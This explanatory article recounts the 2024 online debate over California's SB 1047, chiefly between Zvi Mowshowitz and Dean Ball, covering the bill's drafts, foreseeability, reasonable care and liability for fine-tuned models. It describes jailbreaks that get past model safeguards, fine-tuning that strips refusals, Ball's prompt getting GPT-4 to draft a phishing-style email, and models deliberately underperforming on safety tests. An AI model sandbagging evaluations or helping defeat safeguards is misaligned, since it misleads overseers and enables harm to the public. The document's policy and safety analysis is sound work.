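# The online debate over SB 1047: Zvi Mowshowitz, Dean Ball and other commentators on what AI developers could foresee and prevent

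## What would SB 1047 have required, and who argued about it online?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it on 7 February 2024. The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice co-sponsored it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). A coalition of industry associations opposed it. The legislature passed the bill in August and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

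Most of the companies that build such models have their headquarters in California, so people far outside the state also read the bill. Some of the closest analysis appeared in newsletters and on the web forum LessWrong, where Zvi Mowshowitz defended the bill and Dean Ball opposed it. They repeatedly argued about how far a company can foresee what strangers will do with a general-purpose model, and what it can do to stop them. The bill's wording changed during the debate. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), a dated list of the bill's versions, shows ten amended drafts between introduction and final passage, and several of the disputes depend on which draft a writer was reading.

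### What a developer had to do

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), hereafter the August text, was the version that reached the governor. It applied to "covered models", those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, training it further to change its behaviour, became the developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the compute thresholds, but the dollar thresholds rose only with inflation.

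The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm" that a model caused or "materially enabled". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for. It also included casualties or damage on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision, if a person doing the same thing would be committing a serious crime, and other harms of comparable gravity. The bill did not define "materially enabled", but the phrase is usually read to mean that the model contributed significantly and was more than just one of the tools the culprit used. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

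Before training began, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft and tampering, including by well-resourced attackers, and be able to shut down every copy under its control. The shutdown requirement did not cover copies controlled by others, which mattered for open-weight models because anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters. The developer would also have had to adopt a safety and security protocol, a written plan of tests and safeguards specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. Senior staff would have been responsible for carrying it out, and the company would have had to publish it with redactions.

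Before releasing the model or using it internally for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model.

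Within 30 days of releasing a model, and every year after that, the company's chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign a statement of compliance for the state Attorney General, including an assessment of the risk that the protocol would prove insufficient. The company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as theft of the model's parameters. From January 2026 it would also have had to hire an outside auditor each year. Other provisions would have protected whistleblowers and required operators of very large computing clusters to check their customers' identities. The bill also proposed a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

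The Attorney General could have sued over a violation and asked for an injunction, damages or a fine. The fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a later violation. A fine would have applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a model at the bill's $100 million threshold for training cost, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $10 million, much less than the damages a court might have awarded after a $500 million catastrophe.

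The bill's requirements rested on "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law, which means the caution a prudent person would use in the circumstances. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that California already holds people liable for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. Strict liability is harsher because a defendant must pay whether or not it was careless. Negligence also normally requires foreseeability, meaning that a careful defendant could have anticipated that kind of harm. Under the August text, a court would consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. These factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so a good protocol counted in a developer's favour but did not give it a safe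 harbour, which is a rule that protects a company from liability once it meets a stated standard.

### How the wording changed

The people who argued in February were responding to the bill as Wiener introduced it, which did not contain this language about reasonable care. That version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To do so, the developer had to "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A hazardous capability was the capacity to enable one of the catastrophic harms in a way that would be significantly more difficult without a covered model. Abilities that emerged only after outside experts had modified the model also counted.

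A developer that could make the determination would have certified it under penalty of perjury and been exempt from most of the other duties. Otherwise, it could still train the model if it secured the model, wrote a protocol and saw no unreasonable risk remaining. After training, it would have tested the model and tried again to make the determination. If it still could not certify, it could release the model with reasonable safeguards, again provided that it saw no unreasonable risk remaining. A model could also qualify if it would score below one already cleared, or below a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities.

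The February text defined reasonably foreseeable risks, in a provision that got less attention than it deserved. A developer's determination was unreasonable if the developer had ignored such risks. A risk counted as reasonably foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, a federal or state AI body, or a testing or standards organisation cited by those bodies had identified it by the time of release. This gave developers a fairly concrete list to check. The provision remained in the June text but not in the August text, which left the matter to the general law of negligence.

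Under the first amendments, in March, a developer that made an honest mistake in its determination was not in violation if it reported the determination within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. The California Legislature's text of 8 April 2024 kept the positive safety determination. A later April version renamed it the "limited duty exemption" but kept the words "reasonably exclude". The test for the exemption became "reasonable assurance" only in the text of 5 June 2024, with a note that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The August text has no such exemption.

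| | February text | 5 June text | August text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central test | "Reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, or train and release under safeguards | "Reasonable assurance" of no hazardous capability earns a limited duty exemption; otherwise safeguards | "Reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Covered model | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance; no cost floor | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | The same, plus fine-tunes of at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |
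| Perjury | Applies to the pre-training certification | Applies to certifications before and after training, and to the annual one | No perjury clause |
| State body | Frontier Model Division, in the Department of Technology | Frontier Model Division | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models, in the Government Operations Agency |
| Fines (up to 10%, then 30%) | Share of development cost, excluding labour; no harm needed | Share of training-compute cost; no harm needed; none for violations before 2026 | Share of training-compute cost; only after harm or imminent threat, from January 2026 |

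The Attorney General, not the state body, would have enforced the bill in all three versions. By June, the perjury clause covered certifications that it had not covered in February, but the clause was later removed.

Mowshowitz and Ball both understood the original developer to remain responsible for small fine-tunes made by other people. Read literally, though, the August text's definition of a "covered model derivative" includes only fine-tunes that stay within the compute limit but cost more than $10 million. This looks like a drafting error that a court would have had to resolve.

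### The two main writers

Mowshowitz writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, known for very long weekly surveys of AI news, and cross-posts to LessWrong. He believes that advanced AI could threaten human existence, and he complained that the bill's opening findings omitted this danger. He is usually wary of regulation but made an exception for AI and supported the bill. In *On the Proposed California SB 1047* (2024), he said he was generally against California acting as if it were the federal government, even in a good cause, and called the CalCompute plan a terrible idea.

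Ball writes the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*. According to the Alexander Hamilton Institute, he had directed a programme on state and local government at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. During 2024 he moved to the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. In *California's Effort to Strangle AI* (2024) he stated his main assumption, that open-source AI is a net positive for both innovation and safety, and noted that he was not a lawyer. By August he had added a second premise, that public policy should "react to known facts" and not to guesses about a technology whose course nobody can predict. He accepted some AI regulation, and had argued for reporting requirements on frontier models.

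Ball's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* (2024) noted that he and Mowshowitz disagreed profoundly about existential risk but probably agreed that housing and nuclear power were overregulated. Many others treated a person's position on the bill as a sign of which camp they belonged to. Kevin Frazier, a law professor speaking on a Lawfare podcast after the veto, called the bill a "litmus test" for membership of the AI safety community.

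### From February to the veto

Ball read the bill on the night its text came out and published his critique the same week. He argued that it would effectively outlaw new open-source models, that no developer could rule out misuse in advance, and that its definition of a covered model would include startups. Mowshowitz replied with a clause-by-clause reading of the bill, which was on LessWrong by 14 February. He judged the bill a good-faith effort whose faults were mostly loopholes and weak penalties, and he counted at most three existing models that could qualify as covered: GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and perhaps Claude.

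Ball replied, a week after his first post, that he cared about the models of coming years. He had a point about coverage. The February text set no minimum cost and also covered cheaper models that matched the performance of very large ones, and AI models get cheaper to build at a given level of performance. Mowshowitz was right about the models that existed. The shortcut for models weaker than one already cleared would also have spared many later ones, but only if a frontier developer had first obtained a clearance.

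They also read the perjury clause differently. Ball wrote that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony. He then conceded that perjury usually requires a knowing falsehood, which undercuts his claim. Mowshowitz later made the same point at greater length, and he was right that an honest error is not perjury.

The bill attracted fairly little notice until late April, when a disputed claim that legislators had fast-tracked it set off many objections. Tyler Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, published a statement by Ball, *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), which described parts of the bill as "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law". Ball also wrote that developers would have to "guarantee" that their models lacked hazardous capabilities. That overstated the duty, since a developer could proceed without any certification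 if it accepted the safeguards.

Mowshowitz gathered the objections in *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* (2024) and condensed his answers for the magazine *Asterisk* in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* (2024). Much of what he wrote corrected mistaken claims about the bill. Some critics thought the shutdown duty covered every copy of a model in the world, and the advocacy group Alliance for the Future had circulated a call to action claiming that the new state office could throw developers in jail. Mowshowitz also made an error in his May article, which described the exemption in terms of "reasonable assurance" when the bill's wording was still "reasonably exclude".

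He also conceded two real faults. First, someone could train an existing model much further and leave the original developer responsible for the result. He proposed passing responsibility to the new developer once the extra training reached a quarter of the original compute, or 10^26 operations if that was lower. Second, the bill measured danger against a world with no covered models, so a criminal's ordinary use of a safe model might count against its maker. The June text had a 25 percent rule and measured danger against a world in which exempted models were still available. It also dropped the similar-performance test and added the $100 million floor, which answered much of Ball's worry about startups. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (2024), Mowshowitz called that change "The Big Flip" and thought it severely damaged the bill.

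The most widely read convert to the bill was Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter *Astral Codex Ten*. In *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* (2024) he said he was sceptical at first, because he doubted California's legislature and because people on Twitter claimed the bill would ban open-source AI. Mowshowitz's reading persuaded him that it was "actually a pretty good bill", so his endorsement added reach more than independent analysis.

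In August Wiener adopted many changes that the AI company Anthropic had asked for. Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's co-sponsors, presented them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* (2024) as responses to industry, academic and open-source developers. In his *Guide to SB 1047* (2024), on LessWrong by 20 August, Mowshowitz judged the result "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". Ball, in *SB 1047 is Amended* (2024), still found the bill fundamentally flawed, objecting to the new board, the vagueness of reasonable care, and the ease of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. But he granted that if AI were already as dangerous as the bill's supporters feared, the amended text would be among the lightest ways to deal with it. By then he and Mowshowitz disagreed less about how burdensome the bill was than about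 whether there was enough evidence to justify it.

The Senate had first approved the bill by 32 votes to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The Assembly passed the amended version 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to it 30–9 the next day, according to the bill's entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. While the bill awaited the governor's decision, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson endorsed it in *In Support of SB 1047* (2024) and referred readers to Mowshowitz for details. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), published on 27 September, faulted opponents for misdescribing the required level of confidence, the perjury clause, the shutdown requirement and the range of developers covered.

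Newsom vetoed the bill two days later. Alexander returned to it in *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story* (2024), an account of the campaign that he describes as partisan and that draws mostly on anonymous supporters. In his veto message, which the California State Assembly quoted in its analysis of a later bill, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". But he would not accept a law that lacked an empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities. He also objected that the bill's threshold, based on a model's size and cost, ignored where people used the model and might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed Wiener's SB 53. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the law requires frontier developers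 to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state.

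## Could a developer know in advance that a model would not enable a catastrophe?

Ball mainly objected in February that nobody could honestly make the positive safety determination. To get that exemption before training, a developer had to "reasonably exclude" the possibility that a model it had not built yet would have a hazardous capability. In Hyperdimensional, Ball granted that developers can forecast a model's benchmark scores with reasonable certainty. But he thought those benchmarks were too coarse to reveal every specific ability, and he pointed out that models often pick up unexpected abilities during training.

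Ball argued that even a full list of a model's abilities would not have shown whether it could enable a catastrophe, because the damage from a cyberattack depends on the target's defences. A developer cannot inspect the security of all critical infrastructure, and it cannot count on spotting an attacker, who may never ask for anything suspicious. Ball demonstrated this with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Writing in broken English, he posed as the IT director of a wastewater treatment plant and asked for an email telling all employees to reset their passwords. GPT-4 wrote it. A criminal would have had to supply only the technical parts of the deception, and nothing in the request would have revealed it.

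He then compared AI developers with Apple, which cannot guarantee that a MacBook, especially one it has not yet built, will never cause substantial harm. He noted that every cybercrime requires a computer. In his April statement on Marginal Revolution, he asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have bothered to found Apple if they had been required to sign such a guarantee at the risk of jail.

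### How well the examples fit the bill

The phishing email is a weak example of a hazardous capability. Under the bill's February text, the attack had to cause at least $500 million in damage and be "significantly more difficult" without a covered model. A criminal with poor English could get much the same email from a fluent accomplice, a translation program or a smaller AI model that the bill didn't cover. Ball himself noted that open models as good as GPT-3.5 were appearing almost weekly, and that the bill's compute threshold might not cover even GPT-4. In April he thought such an email would "quite possibly" count, but the test had not changed, and it is hard to see how the email would have met it.

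After further amendments, a reader raised a related objection under Ball's original post. By then the bill excluded harm from information that was publicly accessible elsewhere, and the reader argued that anyone can get an email's wording corrected without a covered model. Ball replied that the bill had improved a great deal, but that he still objected to its unclear safety standards, its unpredictable liability and the new state office. He did not defend the example. The reader was probably right about the result, but the exclusion is an awkward basis for it, because a freshly written email is not information that was already public. The August text offered better grounds, because its cyberattack clause applied only if the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it, and a model that writes a password notice has done neither.

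Ball's point about the target is harder to dismiss. Whether an attack would be significantly more difficult without a model depends on the target's defences. A model adds little at a plant with no security, because almost anyone can get in, but one that finds flaws in software might determine whether an attack on a better-defended plant succeeds. The developer would have had to judge this for many targets it had never seen. It would also have had to allow for what the model could do once others had connected it to tools, data or other software, because the February text counted those changes too.

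The MacBook comparison shows a flaw in the bill's earlier wording, which used a world without covered models as the baseline. If we applied the same test to laptops, the question would be whether a cybercrime would be significantly more difficult without any computer, and it always would be. Mowshowitz later conceded the flaw, and the June text largely repaired it.

The laptop comparison describes the developer's duty less well, because the bill never required a guarantee. The clause on weapons also arose mainly from the worry that a model could supply expertise its user lacked, which a laptop does not do.

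### What had to happen before training

Mowshowitz replied that nobody was proposing a standard that a product could never do harm. He argued that the bill placed real burdens only on frontier models, and that a developer that could not certify its model before training could wait, then test and certify the finished model. He called this an "escape clause" and wrote that he saw no precautionary rule that applied before training. In his rebuttal in Hyperdimensional, Ball called Mowshowitz "unambiguously wrong", quoting the provision that began "Before initiating training" and listing what a developor had to do if it had not certified its model.

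Ball was right that duties such as securing the model and writing a protocol applied before training. Mowshowitz had listed most of them earlier in the same post, so he presumably meant that none of them prevented training. But the last item on the list barred a developer from starting to train if an unreasonable risk remained that someone, or the model itself, might use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. Ball had quoted that item in his first post but left it out of the rebuttal, where it would have been his best evidence.

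Even so, "precautionary principle" overstates what the provision required. A developer could train a model that might turn out to be dangerous, as long as the remaining risk was not unreasonable. Several other duties, such as guarding against theft, did not require forecasting the model's abilities. The protocol did require some foresight, because it had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would either avoid producing a hazardous capability or have safeguards sufficient to prevent critical harm from one. It also had to specify which tests and results would be enough to rule out such a capability. This is easier than Ball's argument suggests, because a developer can decide what result would worry it before it knows the result.

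Mowshowitz and Ball agreed more than their tone implied about whether anyone could know a model's safety before training. Mowshowitz wrote that if a model is worth training, "you likely cannot actually know its safety in advance". But he drew the opposite lesson from Ball, and worried that certification was too easy for models weaker than one already cleared. A developer might hold down its own model's scores, or the earlier developer might have inflated the cleared model's scores. The new model might also perform better than predicted or deliberately underperform on the tests, and the benchmarks might not measure the dangerous abilities.

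Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, analysed the exemption on LessWrong after the April amendments renamed it. On his reading, developers would claim it before training only if they expected a model to be weaker than one that was already exempt or plainly harmless. He guessed that about three frontier organisations would have to test their models after training to show that they qualified, and that everyone else could rely on those results. He thought the next generation of models, such as GPT-5, would probably lack hazardous capabilities, so exemptions would be common.

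Greenblatt supported the bill, but he would have opposed it if he had expected courts to overturn exemptions for models that developers could clear fairly confidently, as he thought they could clear GPT-4. He also asked what would happen to a company that had relied on another company's exemption if a court later struck that exemption down, which the bill did not specify. He regretted the legislature's decision to remove the exemption because he thought it would make compliance more expensive without making anyone safer.

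### What a wrong prediction would have cost

Ball wrote in his rebuttal that a mistaken determination could bring up to four years in jail, although he conceded in the same paragraph that perjury was a poor fit for an uncertain forecast. Senator Wiener later told the bill's critics that "incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury", as Brookings reports. The developer also had to state the basis for its conclusion in the certification. A company would therefore have had reason to worry about prosecution if it hid an alarming test result, but not if it reported its evidence honestly and guessed wrong.

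A developer that made an unreasonable determination still had to meet the bill's other duties, and could have faced a civil fine for skipping them. A determination was unreasonable if it ignored foreseeable risks, which the February text limited to those that someone else had already identified. That partly answers Ball's point about emergent abilities. But the cut-off was the model's release, not the date of the determination, so if a developer certified its model before training, its determination could have become unreasonable because of something another laboratory discovered months later.

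### Whether the danger is in the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, made a more general version of Ball's argument a month after his first post, using the same example. They argued that a phishing email is an ordinary email made malicious by its linked page or attachment, which the model never receives. The only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is therefore to make it refuse to write any emails. Similarly, most of the questions someone seeking biological weapons would ask concern biology in general, so a model that could never help such a person would have to refuse all bioengineering requests.

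Narayanan and Kapoor therefore wanted most defences against misuse to sit outside the model, like the scanners that filter email. They thought testers should look for new offensive abilities early enough for defenders to prepare, rather than ask whether someone could misuse a model, since the answer is always yes. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model, while others belong in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it.

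The essay is persuasive about small, ambiguous requests, but less so about the harms in SB 1047. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended measuring marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. The bill's "significantly more difficult" test was a crude attempt to measure this. Their argument that models lack context also weakens as a model carries out more of an attack. They wanted early warning of models that could scan social media profiles, write the phishing email, take over an account, remove the data and hide the traces. A model that did all of that would have far more evidence of the user's purpose than one that wrote a single email.

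### Foreseeing a kind of harm or its exact path

Ball's points about unexpected abilities and unknown targets matter most if a developer has to foresee the particular route to a disaster. American negligence law has no single rule on whether it must. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) explains that courts consider foreseeability at up to three stages: whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, whether it breached that duty, and whether the breach was closely enough connected to the injury.

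Courts differ most in how they treat foreseeability when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty. Most ask whether the victim's particular injury or risk was foreseeable. Others ask whether the injury belongs to a class of risk that the defendant's conduct created, and a handful consider only the general type of harm. Arizona and Wisconsin have dropped foreseeability from this stage and leave it to juries later in the case.

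In a lawsuit over Ball's wastewater plant, the plaintiff would describe the risk broadly, as criminals using a capable model to attack infrastructure, while the developer would describe it narrowly, as one innocuous email sent to one plant with unique weaknesses. The harm was clearly foreseeable under the broad description, since the bill named cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch, two legal scholars whom Abungu discusses, favour a broad approach, under which a developer can be liable if it should have anticipated the general risk or category of harm.

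Abungu goes further and proposes that courts treat injuries caused by autonomous AI agents as foreseeable, whether they result from misalignment, malfunction or misuse. Abungu argues that developers chose designs whose behaviour they cannot fully predict, and that this choice should not excuse them from liability. The article concerns personal injuries caused by agents that work with little or no human oversight, so it applies only partly to a criminal who plans an attack and uses a chatbot to draft the email.

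If a court took the broad view, Ball's strongest argument would be that a developer could foresee attempts to misuse its model but be unable to prevent them, because it could not tell which of millions of emails was part of an attack.

### What developers have been able to rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards without having determined that the model needed them. The threshold for requiring them was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a capability much like the ones in the bill. Anthropic wrote in *Activating ASL-3 Protections* (2025) that "clearly ruling out" this level of risk was no longer possible in the way it had been for every earlier model.

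This supports Ball on the main factual question. Anthropic could not exclude the danger even after it had trained and tested the model, whereas the February text invited developers to do so before training. But the company had foreseen this kind of danger. When it cleared its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it warned that models in the near future might need the stronger protections.

Anthropic's next step fits Mowshowitz's account of the bill better than Ball's. Anthropic's policy required the stronger safeguards if a model had crossed the threshold or if the company had not yet shown that the model was far enough below it. The February text likewise required safeguards from a developer that could not rule out a hazardous capability. Anthropic applied the safeguards and released the model. It aimed them at help beyond what was already possible without language models, which is close to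 the comparison in the bill. However, Anthropic did this voluntarily, and it ran the model on systems it controlled.

By 2026 Anthropic had stopped trying to rule out that its models could help with known chemical and biological weapons. In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's tests and risks, it treated the model as having this ability. It judged that the model fell short of the higher threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again "with some uncertainty". It would be hard to make a positive safety determination for either model, so under the February text Anthropic would probably have had to take the safeguards route for both.

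The judgments have also become less mechanical. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that confidently ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a different threshold, apparently the one for automating AI research, required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its February 2026 policy puts less weight on ruling capabilities in or out and more on overall risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card. That approach is closer to the bill's August 2024 text, which concerned unreasonable risk, than to its February 2024 text, which concerned excluding a capability.

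All of this evidence comes from one company assessing its own products. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that developers have little incentive to look hard for misuse they cannot prevent, because if they found it, they would have to admit to knowingly releasing a dangerous model. Outsiders can check only part of the work. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) examined the public evidence for the September judgment and noted that it depended on labour-intensive human evaluations. The reviewers knew of no automated test for the higher threshold more recent than an RNA sequence design task from May.

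Cyber capabilities have changed since Ball's 2024 example, in which GPT-4 wrote the email and the criminal did the technical work. By June 2026 Anthropic was reporting that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as developing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. It is much easier to argue that an attack would be significantly more difficult without that kind of help than without an email. Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, only to people and organisations it has vetted.

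## What would reasonable care have demanded once users could misuse or modify a model?

By August 2024, SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care that a model did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if others misused or altered it. This replaced a requirement to certify what the model could not do. Suppose a company spends just over $100 million on computing power to train a model, using more than 10^26 operations, and then publishes the model's trained parameters, or weights. A stranger spends a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning so that the model stops refusing dangerous requests, and uses it in an attack on California's power grid that does $500 million in damage. The company's liability would have depended on several tests, most of which Mowshowitz and Ball interpret differently.

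### One attack, test by test

The August text, enrolled as the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined critical infrastructure as systems whose failure would have a debilitating effect on security, public health or safety in the state. A power grid would qualify, and the damage from the attack reaches the $500 million minimum for a critical harm. But the model must also have conducted the attack or given "precise instructions" for it. Ball complained in Hyperdimensional that nobody could know what this phrase covered until courts had interpreted it, and that on some readings users could jailbreak nearly any existing model into giving such instructions. The phrase is vague, but Ball wrote as if giving the instructions were itself a critical harm, when the clause applied only if mass casualties or $500 million in damage followed. Mowshowitz took the clause to mean precise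 instructions that were unavailable elsewhere, or an attack that the model carried out autonomously. A model that found the grid's weaknesses and planned the attack would probably meet the test on either man's reading.

The company could then argue that its model had not "materially enabled" the attack. Mowshowitz thought the model's contribution had to be "robust and counterfactually important to the outcome". *My takes on SB 1047* (2024), a LessWrong post by a supporter of the bill who had consulted a law professor, gave rough estimates. A model that halved the cost of making a bioweapon probably wouldn't count, because a determined terrorist would pay double, but one that cut the cost a hundredfold probably would. The supporter conceded that material enablement is less settled in law than reasonable care.

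In August, Ball quoted the duty as one about "causing or enabling" a harm and did not discuss the word "materially." The looser phrase he quoted remained in the bill's instructions for testing. He also returned to his comparison with computer makers, imagining a 1980s law that held them responsible for any major harm done with their machines. This imagined law leaves out both material enablement and reasonable care.

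Mowshowitz overstated the test in the other direction. He told open-source critics that "there cannot have been alternative means", so a developer would have no problem if the hacker could have done the same damage with other tools. The bill had no such rule. Its nearest exclusion covered only information that an ordinary person could reasonably have got from somewhere other than a covered model. If the stranger could have hired a skilled hacker instead, that would have been an alternative means, but the exclusion would not have applied because an ordinary person can't look up a hacker's unpublished knowledge. The company would have had to persuade a court that the model's help was immaterial. If the model had carried out the attack itself, an exclusion for information might not have helped the company.

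Readers of *My takes on SB 1047* argued over how much this exclusion would cover. One feared that the law's "ordinary person" knows so little that the exclusion would leave out much of basic computing. Another replied that the test depended on what information such a person could get, regardless of what they already knew, and that smaller AI models could explain most published material to anyone. The reply fits the wording better. It also means that the exclusion would have grown as models outside the bill improved. A draft of SB 53 that the California State Assembly analysed prevented this by dropping the "ordinary person" and requiring that the information be available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data).

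If the model had supplied something new, the case would have depended on whether the company took reasonable care. The bill required a developer's protocol to describe in detail how its tests dealt with later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. A company that had tested only the intact model would therefore have been in a weak position. A company that had removed the safeguards itself, tested the result thoroughly and found little danger would have had a good defence, even if someone later discovered a way to get much more out of the model. The hardest case is a company that found the dangerous ability and published the weights anyway.

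Mowshowitz stressed that reasonable care weighs costs against benefits, unlike nuclear regulation, which in his account demands as much safety as can reasonably be achieved whatever the cost. *My takes on SB 1047* used the example of a driver, who does not have to drive at two miles per hour to avoid every accident. Ball objected that the bill ignored trade-offs, since the steps that make a model harder to misuse might also make it perform worse. Mowshowitz had the better answer on the law, because a court would weigh lost performance against the benefits of the precaution whether or not the bill listed it. But Ball also worried about how juries would apply so open a standard after a disaster, which the bill's wording could not settle.

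### What the company would have owed

If the company had caused the damage by violating the bill, the maximum fine would have been about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, or 2 and 6 percent of the damage. The Attorney General could also have sought damages for the harm, punitive damages and legal fees, and victims would have kept their own right to sue. Most of the financial threat would therefore have come from damages, which a careless company might have had to pay even without the bill.

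Mowshowitz argued that the company would have been liable only if its carelessness, and not just its model, had caused or materially enabled the harm. But the exclusion he seems to have had in mind applied only to harms that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model had not caused or enabled, so it did not apply to harms that a careful release had caused or enabled. He was right in practice about fines, however, because a fine required a violation that itself caused harm or an imminent threat.

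Read literally, the bill counted a fine-tuned model as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so the low-cost fine-tuning here would not have qualified. A court might have avoided this problem by finding that the original model enabled the attack. If the attacker had connected the model to other programs, the court could also have treated it as a derivative because the definition included copies combined with other software.

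If a rival laboratory, instead of a stranger, had spent $12 million on the fine-tuning and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, it would have become the developer of a new covered model, with its own duty of care. If it had spent the same amount but used fewer operations, the result would have remained a derivative of the first company's model. Mowshowitz expected the dollar figure to decide most cases as computing got cheaper, and thought courts would recognize when fine-tuners had split up the work to stay below it. He described responsibility as passing entirely to the fine-tuner. But the bill did not expressly release the original developer, so a victim might still have argued that the developer was careless in publishing the weights.

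### When every model can be jailbroken

Mowshowitz thought Ball's remark that users could jailbreak nearly all models strengthened the case for caution. A developer could, he said, either find defences that worked or test the model on the correct assumption that some users would get past its defences. If it could not take reasonable care to put adequate safeguards in place, he advised it to "halt and catch fire until you have fixed it".

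A reader of Mowshowitz's guide on LessWrong concluded that a developer could lawfully release a jailbreakable model under SB 1047 only if the model was fairly bad. The reader expected that a competent coding model could cause more than $500 million in damage because so much software is insecure, but thought such a model could still do more good than harm. The reader proposed exempting any information a human expert could obtain, perhaps only for cyber risks. Companies with weak security would then have to improve it instead of suing the AI developer.

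The reader underestimated how far reasonable care could account for a model's benefits. The amendment would also have removed much of the bill's protection. Skilled attackers are scarce, and many experts who could help with an attack have scruples, so a model that gives expert help to anyone who asks can be dangerous even if that help doesn't exceed what experts know. But the reader had a point about the targets. California's general rule on ordinary care, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited in its analysis, makes an exception to the extent that injured people brought the harm on themselves, so a grid operator that had ignored known weaknesses might have recovered less in damages. Johnson (2026) reported in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* that cybersecurity experts thought established security controls could largely manage the threat from AI hacking, which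 also puts some of the work on defenders.

Safeguards have improved since the debate but are still unreliable. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) quotes a December 2025 report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute found that, for some kinds of malicious request, jailbreaking the best-protected models now required longer and more sophisticated attacks. But protection varied between models, and the institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

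So Ball's factual claim still held more than a year after the veto, but it supports his legal argument less. If every model has some vulnerability, a court could hardly treat having one as proof of carelessness, because then no company could release anything. It would have to consider how much effort the attack took and how the developer responded to signs of misuse. A company that runs the model on its own systems can look for suspicious patterns of use, verify customers' identities and cut people off. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, cites Anthropic's 2025 report on malicious uses of its Claude models as an example of such monitoring. He considers these measures decidedly imperfect but still substantial protection.

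### Why open-weight models are the hardest case

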